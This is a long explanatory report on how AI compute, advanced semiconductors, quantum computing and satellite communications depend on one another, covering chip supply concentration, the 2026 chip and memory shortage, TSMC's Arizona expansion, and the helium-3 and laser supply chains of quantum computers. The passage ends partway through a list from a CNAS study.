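# How AI, Semiconductors, Quantum Computing and Satellite Communications Depend on One Another, and How Security Analysts Assess Them

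## What does it mean for these technologies to depend on one another?

Many governments now treat AI computing, advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and satellite communications as matters of national security. Each has its own industry and specialists, but they share some materials, factories, suppliers and encryption, so one failure can harm several of them at once. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, supplied much of the vocabulary that analysts use for such links. They wrote about power grids, railways and telecommunications, and their terms apply fairly well to newer technologies, with a few gaps.

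### The four technologies

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it sits in data centres full of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for video-game graphics. A GPU performs many calculations at the same time, which suits the mathematics of AI. According to estimates in the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, the American company Nvidia has over 80% of the market for AI GPUs. Analysts often measure compute by the electricity it draws. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the compute OpenAI uses grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle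 together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

Advanced semiconductors are the chips that do this work, and making one takes three broad steps. Engineers design the circuit with specialised software. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints the pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Packaging firms then cut out the chips, enclose them and test them. For AI chips, the last step includes advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory so that it does not sit idle waiting for data. Nvidia owns no fabs and sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which has about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, according to the OECD. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print those chips, according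 to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress. Nobody can quickly replace a lost link in this chain. An industry executive quoted in the Wilson Center's *The U.S. Needs a Sustained, Comprehensive, and Cohesive Semiconductor National Security Effort* said production takes 400 to 800 process steps over 6 to 18 months.

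A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and for a few kinds of problem it needs far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Companies build qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms or photons, each known as a modality. Stray heat or vibration can scramble a qubit mid-calculation (Rojas, 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*). Error correction spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over several physical ones, so that the machine can detect and repair mistakes. On 30 July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit run of about 15 minutes had met the criteria for quantum advantage, meaning a calculation that no ordinary computer can practically reproduce. The claim is not settled, because other researchers are still looking for ways to reproduce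 such results on ordinary computers (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). In November Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine, Helios, reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% (Hughes, 2026, *'A new record in quantum error correction'*). General-purpose machines will probably need thousands or millions of logical qubits, and they remain some way off.

Communications satellites receive radio signals from the ground and send them back down somewhere else, which connects ships, aircraft, armies and remote villages without a cable. The older kind orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays above one spot. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down. Newer networks such as SpaceX's Starlink fly thousands of satellites a few hundred kilometres up. This shortens the delay, but each satellite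 crosses the sky in minutes, so the network must keep switching users from one to the next. Both kinds need equipment on the ground: user terminals, stations that connect to the internet, and control centres that send the satellites their commands. Encryption protects both the commands and the customers' traffic.

### Dependency, interdependence, shared vulnerability and chokepoint

A dependency is a one-way need, where nobody can make or run one technology without another. *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center* (Stevens, 2026) describes how Quantinuum pairs its quantum processors with conventional processors and GPUs in data centres. The quantum processors need these conventional chips, which can work without a quantum machine.

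Two technologies are interdependent when each needs the other, directly or through other technologies. AI data centres need new chips, and chip designers need computers to run their design software, so chips and computing depend on each other. CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in a reference wiki on infrastructure protection, says that writers treat "dependency" and "interdependency" as synonyms, although the mutual kind "seldom occurs". Many of the links among the four technologies in this report are likewise one-way, with the other technologies depending on chips.

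The standard definition of interdependence is too broad to help much here. *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) follows the 2001 article in calling two infrastructures interdependent when the state of each "influences or is correlated to" the state of the other. Two technologies that use the same gas from the same plant would meet this definition because a shortage would harm both, even if neither needs the other. That case is more exactly called a shared vulnerability, a single point whose failure would harm two or more technologies.

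A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few sources that whoever controls it can stop everything downstream. ASML's machines are a chokepoint for AI chips. They are a shared vulnerability only if a second technology also needs them, which depends on engineering details such as how small the features on a quantum or satellite chip must be. Careless writing on this subject often wrongly assumes that anything critical to one advanced technology is critical to all of them.

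### Four kinds of link

The 2001 article sorts interdependencies into four classes. A physical interdependency exists when each side needs the other's material output. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of a railway and a coal-fired power station, each of which supplies something the other needs to function. Among the four technologies, the clearest physical link is the delivery of finished chips from the fab to the AI data centre, which, like many real cases, runs in only one direction.

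In a cyber interdependency, one technology depends on information from another. In quantum error correction, for example, the quantum processor measures signs of error in its qubits, an ordinary processor works out what went wrong, and the correction has to come back before further errors pile up. If the data stops flowing, the quantum processor may produce nothing useful even though its hardware is in perfect order.

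Geographic interdependency comes from proximity alone. Rinaldi and colleagues describe a power line and a fibre-optic cable carried under the same bridge. Neither normally affects the other, but damage to the bridge can disable both. Similarly, one fire or flood could stop both a quantum processor and a bank of GPUs in the same data centre. The processor and GPUs may also have a cyber link, and Rinaldi and colleagues state that the classes of interdependency can overlap.

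All other links are logical interdependencies, which work through human decisions. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, list markets, laws, regulations and politics among their elements. For example, Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellites, has also begun to rent data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. A financial setback in the satellite business could therefore change how much compute an AI developer can rent, even though no cable or part connects a Starlink satellite to an Anthropic model. Petit and Lewis, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, found that analysts had put logical links into a catch-all category of "human factors" and rarely included them in assessments. That may be tolerable for power and water systems, but it is a serious omission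 for advanced technology because export bans, licences and supply contracts are all logical links.

### How trouble spreads

The typology describes connections but not what happens when something goes wrong. Four patterns of failure are worth separating because each calls for a different remedy.

The simplest case is common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they rely on the same thing, as when one power cut stops every machine in a building. A helium shortage, like the one in 2026, could cause such a failure because chip factories and many quantum computers both use helium. Backing up one technology with another gives no protection if both need the missing input, but a second source, a stockpile or a substitute for that input does help.

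In a cascade, a failure in one system spreads to others that depend on it. *Network resilience* (2020) recounts how the failure of a single satellite, Galaxy 4, cut off service to most pagers in 1998 and disrupted financial and emergency systems. The banks and emergency services had lost a service they relied on, though nothing of their own had failed. Laprie and colleagues also describe escalating failures, in which trouble in one system makes an independent failure elsewhere worse or slower to repair. They also cite the North American blackout of August 2003, when a fault in monitoring software kept operators from containing a power line incident before it spread across the grid. Buffers between systems, such as batteries, spare capacity and manual controls, can stop a cascade. Predicting one takes more than a map of which systems are connected. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction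 for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that purely topological models can mislead, because failures also spread through the way people operate the systems.

Technologies can limit one another by competing for a scarce input, even when nothing has failed. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The CEPA think tank finds bottlenecks in fab capacity, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory, power generation and grid connections. The International Energy Agency finds that electricity supply is barely keeping up, as Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. When AI companies buy up a scarce component, a smaller buyer who builds satellite terminals or quantum control electronics may be unable to get it, even though every factory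 is running at full output. Laprie and colleagues' list of failures understandably does not include this kind of shortage. More production eases the problem, as does a government rule about which buyers are served first.

In the last pattern, an advance in one technology can weaken another. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that satellites, data centres and chip companies now use, and AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in encryption by themselves. In December 2026, after AI companies had disclosed new findings, the US National Security Agency urged owners of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The agencies involved saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Quantum*, a news feed that credits the report to The Record. The only defence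 against this kind of harm is to replace the weakened part in time, because stockpiles and second suppliers don't help.

These patterns can combine. Laprie and colleagues note that a common-cause failure can set off cascades. When damage to one plant causes a shortage, buyers soon start outbidding one another.

### Convergence is a different subject

Policy papers often discuss dependence between technologies alongside technology convergence, which concerns products. *Technological convergence* (Rodríguez, 2025), a working paper for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, defines convergence as two or more technologies developing in parallel and complementing each other until companies can build products that depend on all of them. An example is AI software that analyses satellite images after a disaster. AI and satellites would both continue as before without this product. Conversely, a chip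 factory and a quantum laboratory can compete for the same helium without having a product in common.

Confusing convergence with dependency can lead analysts to record risks that do not yet exist. Rodríguez writes that quantum computing "will be fundamental to powering" technologies such as AI. This forecast of convergence may come true, but today's AI models run without quantum computers. An analyst who recorded it as a current dependency would be guarding against a failure that could not yet harm anyone. A convergent product does inherit the weaknesses of all its components, though, and a customer who comes to rely on it acquires a new dependency.

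### What a national security assessment is for

A national security assessment is a study of how a technology, or the loss of it, could harm a country. Heads of government, ministries and legislatures commission these studies, and civil servants, intelligence agencies, national laboratories and research institutes carry them out. For example, Petit and Lewis mention that Argonne developed for the US Department of Homeland Security a method of assessing infrastructure risk.

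Most assessments weigh three things. Threat is the chance that somebody attempts a disruption, or that an accident or disaster starts one. Vulnerability is the chance that the disruption succeeds once it has started, and consequence is the damage that follows. Analysts often write the result as a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

When the danger is a deliberate attack, an analyst cannot estimate the formula's three numbers, threat, vulnerability and consequence, separately. A hostile state looks for the weakest point first, so its choice of target depends on both the vulnerability and the consequence. The likelihood of an earthquake, by contrast, does not depend on how well a factory has prepared.

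These findings inform decisions about export controls, investment screening, stockpiles and subsidies. Export controls restrict what domestic firms may sell abroad, and they work best where a country or its allies hold a chokepoint. Political scientists call the deliberate use of such positions weaponized interdependence. Investment screening lets a government block foreign purchases of sensitive companies. Stockpiles give a country time to respond to a shortage, if the input can be stored. Subsidies fund a second source, usually years before it produces anything. A 2021 Wilson Center paper argued that the United States was already using several such tools on semiconductors, including export restrictions and an executive order on supply chains, but without a cohesive strategy. It also argued that the debate focused too much on domestic factories and too little on materials, equipment, design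 tools and packaging.

That complaint concerned a single technology. With four, someone has to decide how many assessments to commission, and an example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that two technologies each have a one-in-ten chance of losing a vital supply in a given year. If their suppliers are independent, the chance that both lose their supply that year is one in a hundred. If they share one supplier, it is one in ten. Analysts who assessed each technology separately would correctly report a one-in-ten risk in both cases, but they would not see that sharing a supplier makes losing both supplies ten times as likely. This difference is important when one technology is the other's backup, or when a government has a single reserve to cover both.

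A joint assessment requires specialists from several fields and a great deal of data about suppliers. If the technologies turn out to have little in common, the extra work yields only generalities. Whether a government should commission one assessment or several therefore depends on how much the four technologies share.

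## What does AI computing depend on?

AI computing is a good place to start looking for what the four technologies share, because quantum computers and satellites need chips too. This section follows the supply chain of an AI accelerator, a processor specialised for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known accelerators, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. The chain has seven stages, from the initial design to a working data centre, and they differ greatly in how quickly anyone could replace a lost supplier.

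### From design software to the power grid

Engineers first describe the circuit in electronic design automation software, which lays out billions of transistors and checks the design before manufacturing. Most of this software comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and one German company, Siemens. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of each layer of AI supply, puts the top three firms' share at 74%. A designer who lost one vendor could move to another, but converting the design and repeating much of the checking could easily take months. A new vendor would probably need years to develop competing software, because it has to closely match each foundry's manufacturing process.

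ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which it assembles in the Netherlands, print the finest layers of the circuit. ASML began work on the technology in the 1990s, and chipmakers started using it in mass production only around 2019, so a competitor starting today might well need more than a decade. If chipmakers lost access to ASML, they could keep using the machines already in their fabs for as long as they had spare parts and engineers to service them.

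The foundry, nearly always TSMC, builds the chip layer by layer in a clean room, where one speck of dust can ruin it. According to Akimitsu, Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips, which perform calculations, unlike memory chips, which store data. That figure comes from a 2021 study, before TSMC began production in Arizona, but no other source suggests that Taiwan's share has fallen far. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Customers must then test their designs on the new line. A fab also needs a constant supply of chemicals and gases, including helium.

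High-bandwidth memory comes from three other companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, which make all of it by stacking ordinary memory chips. More than 20 significant companies made memory in the 1990s, but repeated booms and busts bankrupted most of them. Replacing one of the three remaining companies would also take years, because a memory fab needs the same kind of clean room as a logic fab.

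Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), and TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is building one of the world's largest packaging bases in the town of Taibao. Packaging lines are only slightly quicker to build than fabs. TSMC began work on its first American packaging plant in 2026 and aims to have it running before 2029, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026).

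Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta, which have factories in several countries, assemble most of the servers that house the finished accelerators. Assembly is the easiest stage to move. The servers' general-purpose processors (CPUs) and networking chips are harder to replace because they also start out as logic wafers. CNAS expects a shortage of CPUs too, as AI systems take on tasks that need them, such as web browsing.

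Finally, AI computing depends on electricity, but no single company or foreign country controls its supply. Akimitsu reports that in the United States a typical new power plant waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two in 2008, and that a new transmission line can take four to eight years. Shortages are often local. Marciniak (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that from 2022 some housing developers in West London were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection, partly because data centres had taken the spare capacity. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of electricity in 2024, new ones must now provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand.

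### Putting a number on concentration

Economists usually measure how few suppliers a market has with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each supplier's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring each supplier's market share gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones. If the three makers of high-bandwidth memory held 57%, 22% and 21% of the market, the score would be 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 2.4 in this example.

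Akimitsu applied this one scale to the whole supply chain, with data as of July 2026.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
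| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu concludes from this that public debate about monopoly in AI has wrongly focused on the developers of AI models, who face far more competition than the suppliers far up their supply chain. Competition law can do little about those suppliers, because many are foreign companies or state-backed refiners of minerals such as gallium.

The pattern is convincing for the chip layers, but the numbers vary in quality, as Akimitsu acknowledges by grading each one. The score for AI models uses one day of July data from a single service, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to different models. The cloud score uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing power. The memory and packaging scores use market-research estimates, which shift from quarter to quarter, but small errors in them matter little. For example, the packaging score is TSMC's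 90% share squared, or 8,100, and it would rise only to 8,200 if one rival held the entire remaining 10%.

A bigger problem is that the scores in the table count companies, whereas those for minerals count countries, and this choice can reverse the result. Akimitsu's score for the developers of leading models is around 500 by company but above 5,000 by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Akimitsu gives no score for leading-edge fabrication, but Taiwan's 92% share alone would add 8,464 to a country-based one. The scores also depend on how the market is defined. The packaging figure covers CoWoS, which is TSMC's own technology, so TSMC's high share is partly a matter of definition. Akimitsu justifies this narrow category on the grounds that buyers have no ready substitute, which may be true today, but the index doesn't measure whether substitutes exist.

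Analysts also cannot tell from a high score whether a supplier would ever withhold its product. ASML and TSMC make their money by selling, so an earthquake, a war or a government order seems more likely to stop supply than a decision by either company.

Akimitsu does add one useful test of what a stoppage would cost. If a product's makers cannot change how much of an input they use, a small rise in the input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. An input that accounts for 0.1% of a chip's cost could double in price and make the chip only 0.1% more expensive. If the input disappears, however, nobody can make the chip. In 2021, car makers could not finish vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the industry $210 billion in revenue that year.

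### The shortage of 2026

In 2024 and 2025, power for data centres was the most common limit on new AI computing. CNAS found that by early 2026 the tightest limit was the chips, particularly logic wafers and memory.

TSMC makes the logic chips for Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators and Google's seventh-generation TPU on its 3-nanometre lines (the figure names a manufacturing generation, not a measured size). Those lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100% by the end of the year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. Customers have booked the company's newer 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. TSMC reportedly refused requests for more production from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs chips with Google.

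Memory supply is similarly constrained, and OpenAI's chief operating officer called memory the bottleneck in March. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and laptops. Each gigabyte that manufacturers add for AI therefore leaves several fewer gigabytes for other buyers. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025.

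The packaging shortage that held back AI chips in 2023 has eased since TSMC expanded capacity, although limited packaging reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million. Power is still the main limit for some companies, including Microsoft, which named energy as its main worry in late 2025. The two limits also affect each other, because a company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

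The HHI would not have predicted these shortages. Memory has been scarcer than packaging even though its score is about half as high, and electricity has no score. The HHI measures how much depends on one supplier, but a shortage depends on how fast demand grows and how much suppliers invested several years earlier. Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and cut their investment, and TSMC spent less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Both had reason to be careful, since buyers had double-booked orders during the pandemic shortage and left manufacturers with idle capacity when it ended.

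Rental prices show the effect on users. The cost of computing normally falls as better chips arrive, yet by spring 2026 renting an H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2023, cost more than several years earlier. CNAS also cites a Silicon Data index of rental prices for the newer B200, which rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to $5.04 in mid-March. Anthropic tightened customers' usage limits at peak hours.

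Buyers outside AI have done worse. Industry analysts expected expensive memory to shrink the smartphone market by 13% in 2026 and the personal computer market by 11%. University researchers have little hope of matching the AI companies' bids. Congress gave $30 million for the year to the National AI Research Resource, which provides these researchers with computing power, while the largest technology companies planned to invest about $690 billion. TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when others would pay more, but this does not help small newcomers.

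This evidence warrants some caution. CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling AI chips to China, and it bases much of its case on statements by executives. A supplier gains bargaining power by announcing that it has sold out, and an AI company can blame a lack of chips for a disappointing service. However, the prices and full production lines also suggest a shortage, and they are harder to explain by self-interest.

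Later news suggests the shortage has not ended. In April TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C. C. Wei, said supply would not meet demand until 2027. On an investor call in October, he said the gap was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that suppliers came away from the call struck by how openly TSMC now asserts its bargaining power. The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

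### Do chipmakers need AI in return?

Chipmakers use AI. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google says it has used the method for several generations of TPU. Other researchers tried to reproduce the work and disputed that it beat existing software. Synopsys and Cadence now sell tools that use AI to search through possible layouts. In manufacturing, TSMC has adopted Nvidia's cuLitho software, which runs on GPUs and calculates the mask patterns that lithography machines project onto the wafer.

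It is much less clear that chipmakers depend on these tools. Many of the published gains were reported by companies that sell the tools or the chips. Engineers also designed several generations of accelerators without them, so losing them would probably make the next generation later and more expensive but not prevent it. The mask calculations that cuLitho speeds up need a great deal of computing power whether or not they involve an AI model. In that sense a fab does need chips from earlier fabs, though it can run the same calculations more slowly on ordinary processors.

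Chipmakers' financial dependence on AI is better documented. According to 郑, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion this year, largely because it expects AI companies to keep buying. Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. If it collapsed, TSMC would lose much of the income that pays for new fabs, which would affect phone makers and everyone else who buys advanced chips.

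### Fabs outside Taiwan

On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab in Phoenix, Arizona. AMD (2026), one of TSMC's main customers, also announced the ceremony. TSMC's planned investment there has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says that sum will fund 12 fabs and packaging plants. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that President Trump put the figure at $365 billion at the ceremony and that TSMC corrected it.

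Only the first of these fabs makes chips. It has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, including more than 100 million for Apple in 2026. TSMC finished the building for the second in 2025 and expects it to make 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027. Until then, Arizona cannot make the logic for Vera Rubin or Google's seventh-generation TPU. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third fab will receive its equipment in September 2027. TSMC expects volume production there by the end of the decade. Customers reserved all of the fourth fab's output before construction began. The fifth has no public production date.

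Wafers made in Phoenix also need packaging. Until TSMC's American packaging plant opens, an accelerator that uses CoWoS will depend heavily on Taiwan, even if its logic chips are made in Arizona. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Brackett (2026) calls packaging a bottleneck for American capacity and asks Congress to subsidise it explicitly.

TSMC is meanwhile expanding faster at home than abroad. Over the next few years it plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, 郑 reports, and its overseas plants still cost more to run. Taiwan's share of leading-edge production will therefore probably fall slowly, even as output in other countries grows quickly.

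A TSMC fab in Arizona protects customers against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, but much less against trouble inside TSMC, and not at all against the loss of ASML. To protect themselves against trouble inside TSMC, customers would need a second foundry. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but CNAS sees no viable alternative that could absorb a surge in demand. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip project, Terafab. TSMC is discussing a partnership with them on the condition that TSMC operates the factory.

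Brackett thinks the risk of concentration is far from resolved, and warns that the attention to leading-edge GPUs has left other chips neglected, such as field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Defence systems and telecommunications networks rely on FPGAs, which are made on older types of production line. China has built huge state-backed capacity in these older types, and the new fabs in Phoenix will not make those chips.

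## What do quantum computers need, and how much of it do they share with AI chips?

Quantum computers need FPGAs too, because engineers build most qubit controllers from them. The qubits mostly come from a different industry, which relies on rare isotopes, precise lasers and extreme refrigeration that AI chipmakers don't need. The two industries overlap mainly in factory tools and in the ordinary electronics around the qubits, and the amount of overlap depends on the type of qubit.

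### What each kind of qubit needs

Superconducting qubits, which IBM and Google build, are tiny circuits made of metals such as aluminium, niobium or tantalum. They run at about one or two hundredths of a degree above absolute zero, so each processor sits inside a dilution refrigerator, which needs the rare isotope helium-3. The metal films must also be extremely clean, since a few stray atoms at a surface can make a qubit lose its state.

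Spin qubits store information in the magnetic orientation of a single electron, usually in silicon. They need the same refrigerators and a purified form of silicon. About 5% of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nuclei behave like small magnets and disturb the electron, so companies prefer material enriched in silicon-28. Only a few plants make it, including some in Russia and South Africa, according to *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, a CNAS study by Vidal Bustamante and Burke (2026). They estimate that the United States uses about 10 kilograms a year, which leaves little commercial reason to build another plant.

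Neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines use individual atoms as qubits and hold them in a vacuum. Lasers cool the atoms, operate on them and read out the results. Each laser has to match a colour that the atom absorbs, and one processor may need dozens of separate beams. Even a small laser system with several colours can cost more than $1 million. The leading suppliers include TOPTICA of Germany, Hamamatsu of Japan and PreciLasers of China. These machines can mostly operate near room temperature.

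Photonic computers send single particles of light, called photons, through channels on a chip. A lost photon takes its information with it, so the chips need materials that absorb and scatter very little light. One such material is thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal that changes how light passes through it when a voltage is applied. American companies grow the crystal but do not make the thin wafers on a commercial scale. Two Chinese and two Japanese companies dominate the wafer market. The photon detectors must be cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero or slightly colder, and ordinary helium is usually enough for this.

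A few companies use defects in diamond as qubits. They need unusually pure diamond, and the best-known source is the British firm Element Six.

Most atom and ion machines don't need helium-3, but writers often overlook such differences. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, claims that "everyone in quantum needs" it. *Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicts that helium-3 will limit superconducting machines, while lasers, optics and vacuum equipment will limit atomic ones. This variety protects the field as a whole better than it protects any one company. If helium-3 ran out, a company using trapped ions could carry on, but IBM could not expand its fleet of superconducting machines.

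### How a dilution refrigerator works

A pulse-tube cooler, which repeatedly compresses and expands ordinary helium gas, first brings the equipment down to about 3 kelvin, or three degrees above absolute zero. A separate circuit containing both helium-3 and helium-4, the common isotope, then cools it below 10 millikelvin, as PostQuantum's *Building Quantum Computers* describes. The second circuit works as follows:

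1. The helium mixture condenses and, below about 0.87 kelvin, separates into two layers like oil and water. The upper layer is nearly pure helium-3. The lower layer is mostly helium-4, with about 6.6% helium-3 dissolved in it once the liquid is very cold.
2. In the mixing chamber, the coldest part of the machine, helium-3 atoms cross from the upper layer into the lower one. Crossing absorbs heat, much as evaporation does. The quantum processor hangs from a metal plate attached to this chamber and loses heat to it.
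3. A tube connects the lower layer to a warmer chamber, the still, at about 0.7 kelvin. Helium-3 evaporates there far more readily than helium-4, and a pump draws it off. More helium-3 then crosses the boundary in the mixing chamber to replace it.
4. The pump sends the helium-3 back down through the machine. Cold liquid flowing the other way cools it again before it rejoins the upper layer.

Ordinary evaporation gets weaker as the temperature falls, because fewer atoms have enough energy to leave the liquid. Dilution keeps working because helium-4 can dissolve some helium-3 even close to absolute zero. This depends on helium-3 atoms being fermions, which cannot occupy the same quantum state, and helium-4 atoms being bosons, which form a superfluid that helium-3 moves through almost freely. PostQuantum notes that no other stable fermionic fluid exists for this purpose, so engineers who want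 to avoid helium-3 need a different cooling method.

### Where helium-3 comes from

Natural helium contains only about two parts per million of helium-3, according to *Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* (2026). Most helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the United States and Russia keep for nuclear weapons. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, which governments cannot shorten, so they can raise helium-3 output only by making or collecting more tritium. The helium shortage of 2026 mainly involved helium-4, which has a separate supply chain.

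Vidal Bustamante and Burke report that the US Department of Energy distributes 8,000 to 10,000 litres of helium-3 a year. Since 2022 the French company Air Liquide has also sold helium-3 from Canadian reactors, which adds an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 litres. They put the price at $2,500 to $3,000 a litre. A typical refrigerator needs about 18 litres, worth roughly $50,000, and recirculates the gas indefinitely unless it leaks. A cut in supply would therefore stop companies from filling new refrigerators but leave existing ones running.

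This makes future demand hard to estimate. Vidal Bustamante and Burke write that the best refrigerators today can hold about 1,000 qubits, and that a million-qubit machine would need dozens of them. These figures are inconsistent, because a million qubits at 1,000 per refrigerator would take a thousand refrigerators. At 18 litres of helium-3 each, fifty refrigerators would need 900 litres. A thousand would need 18,000 litres, which is more than the Department of Energy and Air Liquide together produce in a year at the lower estimates. The risk of a shortage therefore depends heavily on how many qubits engineers can fit into each refrigerator. PostQuantum agrees that helium-3 is scarce but argues that the forecasts used to justify mining it on the Moon misunderstand how refrigerators use the gas.

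Helium-3 has run short before. In 2009 Physics Today reported that the price had risen from around $100 a litre to over $2,000 within a couple of years. Security agencies had installed large numbers of radiation detectors filled with the gas. Newer detectors work without it, and Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that recycling the gas from old ones could meet American quantum demand for close to a decade.

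Companies are also looking for new sources of helium-3. The Quantum Insider's *Maybell Quantum Secures Helium-3 Supply from Interlune for Scalable Cryogenics* announces that Maybell, an American refrigerator maker, will buy thousands of litres from Interlune for delivery between 2029 and 2035. Interlune hopes to collect the gas from lunar soil and from ordinary helium on Earth. Savitsky (2026) reports in *As helium-3 runs scarce, researchers seek new ways to chill quantum computers* that researchers are trying to replace helium-3 with magnetic cooling. In this method, a magnetic field lines up the atoms in a solid, which then absorbs heat when the field is removed.

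Bluefors of Finland has more than 65% of the refrigerator market. That share alone adds over 4,200 points to the market's HHI, a measure of concentration, which is about as much as the whole score for high-bandwidth memory. Still, Bluefors would probably be easier to replace than a memory maker, because several smaller firms already sell working machines. According to ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base*, an interview with Vidal Bustamante, China went from no suppliers to more than the rest of the world combined in two years after export restrictions. Few of those suppliers sell much abroad yet.

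The pulse-tube coolers have a less obvious weakness. They store and release heat using compounds of the rare-earth metals holmium and gadolinium, and two Japanese companies, Toshiba and Konoshima Chemical, make almost all of them. Photonic computers avoid helium-3 but use coolers with the same materials, so losing either company could harm both superconducting and photonic machines.

### What the CNAS study found

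Between 2025 and February 2026, Vidal Bustamante and Burke held a private roundtable, interviewed more than 30 people from government, industry and universities, and reviewed published documents. Three outside experts then commented on a draft. They describe in detail where specialists see problems, but do not measure how likely each problem is or how much damage it would do.

The study sorts weak points into three categories, which can overlap:

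- Foreign dependence means that the United States gets an input mainly or entirely from abroad, as with thin-film lithium niobate. The authors recommend securing supplies from allies while building domestic production.
- Insufficient domestic capacity means that American suppliers exist but are too few, too small or too financially fragile. Government orders, loans and tax credits could help them expand.
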